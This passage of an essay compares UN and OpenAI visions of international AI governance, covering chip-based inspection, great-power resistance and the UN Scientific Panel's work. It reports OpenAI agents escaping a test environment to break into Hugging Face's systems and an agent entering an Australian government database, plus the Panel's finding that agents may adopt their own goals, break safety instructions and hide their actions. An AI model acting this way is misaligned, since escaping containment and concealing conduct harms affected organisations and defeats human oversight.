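- Someone might be about to develop AI that people could not control or contain.
- Developers might deploy systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state.
- AI might show signs of superintelligence, which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

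The agency could then monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, check compliance and coordinate emergency responses. This is a detailed version of Gill's accordion, and it has the same weakness. The Advisory Body warned that, with systems this fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. It proposed keeping watch through scientific assessments and regular dialogue. But governments would still decide whether to start negotiations, so crossing a threshold would not trigger anything automatically.

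At a press conference in New York in September 2024, Gill said the panel had decided that "for now" the UN did not need such an agency, according to Ermert's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*. He added that governments could reconsider if growing risks made certain functions necessary. These remarks come from an English translation of a German article, so his exact wording is uncertain.

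Gill said "for now" when describing a group decision, so the phrase does not show whether he agreed with the decision. The report represented a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. A year earlier, he had hoped governments would create an agency at the same summit.

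## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

Gill and Altman disagree mostly on practical questions: whether inspection could work, whether the strongest states would accept it, and when the danger becomes great enough to insist on it. Governments began building Gill's alternative, a network of institutions, in 2025, so it now has a short record.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

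About two weeks after Guterres first endorsed an AI agency, the London think tank Chatham House published a direct rebuttal, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). Afina and Lewis contrasted nuclear materials with software, as the Advisory Body would in 2024. They added that nuclear materials leave measurable traces, so a routine inspection can detect tiny amounts, whereas people can copy AI, especially when developers release it openly. They also saw no hard evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do before the IAEA existed.

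They acknowledged that training AI can take supercomputers and heavy investment. Supporters of inspection build on that point, because chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts one of the IAEA's methods, checking a facility's design, to make sure a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared computers. Infrared satellite images and suppliers' records could help find secret sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries jointly watch the gates and fences of data centres so that no one can move chips in or out unnoticed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring at missile plants under the START treaty. The paper rates joint monitoring of data centres as highly feasible within two years, since they already have fences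 and cameras.

The equipment is also concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to Scientific Panel figures cited by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Inspectors with access to these two countries could therefore see most of that computing power.

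But a count of chips shows how much computing power a developer has, not what its models do. Inspectors who looked more closely might learn trade secrets. To limit that risk, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial visits to only the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

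Developers could also spread training over many small data centres, which would be harder to find, though whistleblowers and records of each chip's owners would still help. Inspecting the largest training projects looks feasible, but the Chatham House objection holds once a developer has released a finished model for anyone to download. Whistleblowers and ownership records would then help little, and recalling a model that thousands of people have copied does not look feasible. The agency OpenAI proposed would need to do more than count chips, because it was also supposed to restrict how widely developers deployed their systems.

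Afina and Lewis preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Such a regulator would examine the product itself, but the FDA is a national body. Internationally, they suggested an agency inspired by the IPCC, or a bigger role for an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms.

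Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues sought a middle way in their August 2023 white paper, *International governance of civilian AI*, by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of monitoring companies. As TIME describes the plan, the organisation would work on standards with national regulators and judge whether each country met them. Other governments would shut companies from uncertified countries out of their markets and restrict chip exports to those countries. Trager told TIME that powerful states were more likely to sign because this approach was less intrusive.

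The UN's aviation and maritime agencies inspired the idea, which fits Gill's thinking better than an inspectorate does because national regulators would keep their powers. But it depends on those regulators existing, and Gill told Cheney in February 2026 that national AI legislation was sometimes missing. The penalty would also deter a small country much more than the United States, since few governments could realistically shut out the country with three quarters of the computing power.

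### Whether the United States, China and Russia would agree

Under the nuclear bargain, the heaviest obligations fall on states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers never accepted compulsory safeguards for themselves. The IAEA is therefore a poor precedent for an AI inspectorate, which would most need to inspect the countries leading in AI because they have the large data centres.

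In July 2023 Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Security Council that Moscow was "opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI", TIME reported. Russia held to that position when the Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026. Another Russian deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

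The United States at first went along with the UN's plans, and the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025 (EJIL: Talk!, *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026). A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, dismissed existential risk before the Security Council as an "ideological fixation" (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the Panel's 40 members, and the US delegation in New Delhi warned against centralised control of AI. In September Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

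This is strong evidence against a universal agency with inspectors in the near future, and it supports the Advisory Body's judgement in 2024 that governments had little appetite for one. But it does not show that the refusal is permanent. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and in the early 1970s the two superpowers began with agreements that each could check from a distance, using satellites and seismographs.

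A similar start may be possible with AI. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher who had studied AI policy in Beijing, predicted in 2023 that China would agree only to a deal tightly focused on shared problems, such as testing whether models increase the risk of biological attacks. Dario Amodei also proposed narrow agreements to the Security Council in September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He wanted agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states verify each other's commitments.

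In a July 2026 article for the Financial Times, Altman proposed another way round the problem: a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give its technology to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This exchange of access for restraint is close to the IAEA's original bargain. American leadership might make the forum easier for Washington to accept, but would probably make it harder for Beijing and Moscow. Gill wants every country to have a say, so he probably wouldn't see a forum led by one country as a substitute for the UN.

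### How much risk is enough

On 15 May 2026 Gill told a conference at Seattle University that AI was a "relatively minor risk" for the moment, according to GeekWire (2026). He warned that it could become a systemic one, and that it might soon get past cybersecurity defences, speed up armed conflict and leave people unable to tell what was true. Three months earlier Altman had said that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away. If Altman is right, governments need to start building an inspectorate now, whereas on Gill's view they have some time to build up their own skills and regulators first.

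In October, Gill told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»*, 2026) that debates about when a risk will arrive can become as pointless as counting angels on the head of a pin. The UN prefers to ask which people and institutions are most vulnerable. By that measure, he considered inequality the greatest risk, because AI makes some people richer and more powerful and leaves many others behind. The headline quotes him as saying that he does not think AI can destroy humanity by itself.

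His approach draws attention to harm that people already suffer, but it is not much help in deciding when to tighten international control. In 2023 Gill said the "accordion" could expand if there was "a burgeoning risk". The first serious test of that condition came in July 2026, within two months of his Seattle speech, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

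The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident in its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of AI if a system had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider that uncertainty reassuring.

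The incident meets Gill's condition by any ordinary meaning of "burgeoning". He had named the defeat of cybersecurity defences as one sign of a more serious risk, and it happened almost at once. Another case emerged on the day of the Council's September meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Hugging Face incident does not appear to meet the stricter thresholds that the Advisory Body set in 2024, because investigators could trace the agents to a known company and people did stop them. The Panel's brief gives reason to think that the first threshold, AI that people cannot control or contain, is closer than it looked in 2024, but not that anyone has crossed it.

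The UN reacted quickly, at least in words. Shortly before the General Assembly's main debate, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. France then convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI. At the meeting, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. He also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Altman asked for faster incident reporting. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do, but warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

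Gill's office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so he is close to this work, though he does not direct its findings. His own demands in October were more traditional than Bengio's licences. Kommersant's short report of the interview quotes him as saying that companies that release unsafe products must answer for them, and that commanders remain responsible for their use of AI in war. He thought states could rely on existing international law for now.

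Bill Drexel had expected a serious incident to create the political will for stronger control. So far this one has led to proposals, a study and an agreement between two governments to deal with incidents, but no international body has gained the power to inspect a developer. The incident may not have been serious enough, since the agents did no lasting damage on a scale that voters would notice. That is worrying because Drexel's plan and Gill's both rely on governments acting before an incident becomes a catastrophe. In its July report, before the incident became public, the Panel warned that policymakers need solid evidence to regulate AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it.

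### What the UN's network has achieved

Gill's network has two main parts at the UN, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. He told his Seattle audience that the Panel followed the IPCC's model, but governments changed the model a good deal. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains how in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Unlike the IPCC, the AI Panel has no plenary of governments to set its rules or approve its summaries. Its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs write the rules, because governments could not agree on them and passed a vague resolution instead. Oweke says developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

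Governments also tried to protect the Panel from the UN, where agencies compete for money and responsibilities. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to Gill's office and looked to a wider group of UN agencies for support. In practice, Gill and his office coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The Panel's press release describes their role as support and says the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

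Because it has no plenary, the Panel can publish quickly and write bluntly. It published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after the event, and it could write that the traditional model of safeguarding AI was "unravelling" without clearing the word with 193 governments. The IPCC could hardly have done this. But governments can more easily ignore text they haven't approved. The briefs also go through less scientific review than the annual reports, and they cover only civilian AI, so the Panel cannot assess the military uses that worry many states.

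The panel's membership is more geographically balanced than the AI industry. The United States and China have two members each and Africa has seven, GeekWire reports. But four of the 40 experts work mainly for large US technology companies, and Oweke thinks this could make it hard for the panel to be independent of the industry.

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that AI agents' ability to do software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, it also found that there are already more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, but that people rarely test whether they work. AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A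 week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues objected in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

The report was meant to inform the first full meeting of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released the resulting 18-page summary on 8 September. It lists points of agreement, such as protecting children from harm by AI, but is not binding.

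The consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, showed why agreement is difficult. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Gill's emphasis on inequality is therefore close to what most governments want from the UN, and Altman's priority has more support outside government. States were also divided over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, but the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI as the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

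The network has made little progress in raising the money needed for access. New Kerala's *UN Envoy* reports that Gill promoted a proposed global AI fund at the New Delhi summit in February. In July Guterres was still saying that he would soon recommend it. Even if the fund reached its $3 billion target, it would be worth less than 1% of what private investors had put into AI infrastructure in the previous year. In Seattle Gill said that researchers and developers across Africa had fewer than 1,000 advanced chips available for training models on local languages, while big companies use millions.

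China has begun to build a network of its own. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China presents as a way to help other countries develop AI. No Western country signed, and few African ones did. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. The United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. Several participants feared the two projects would together split AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp. If that happens, a common forum will be more important but harder to run.

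Critics of the UN's approach can point out that nobody in this network can enter a data centre or stop a dangerous release. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies a deeper problem, which is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pushes it towards the least that all of them will accept. Some of the experts in Tanner's discussion found the Geneva talks abstract, with no clear path forward.

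The defenders reply that there is no alternative. Oweke writes that if the Panel fails to win authority, no other institution has the same combination of scope, representation and standing. In November, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) described the UN as a leading force in responding to AI and called the choice of Guterres's successor critical. Gill called the Panel "a good start" and has said that AI governance is a "sovereign decision" on which the UN will not instruct countries.

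The defenders are right about what governments would accept in 2025, since the United States voted against the Panel's members even under this weak arrangement. That makes the arrangement a sensible beginning, but it will become a form of control only if governments later give it more powers, and the General Assembly has given them little time to get used to the idea. The Panel has a three-year mandate. The Dialogue is so far authorised to meet only once more, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, where its new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on the main issues.
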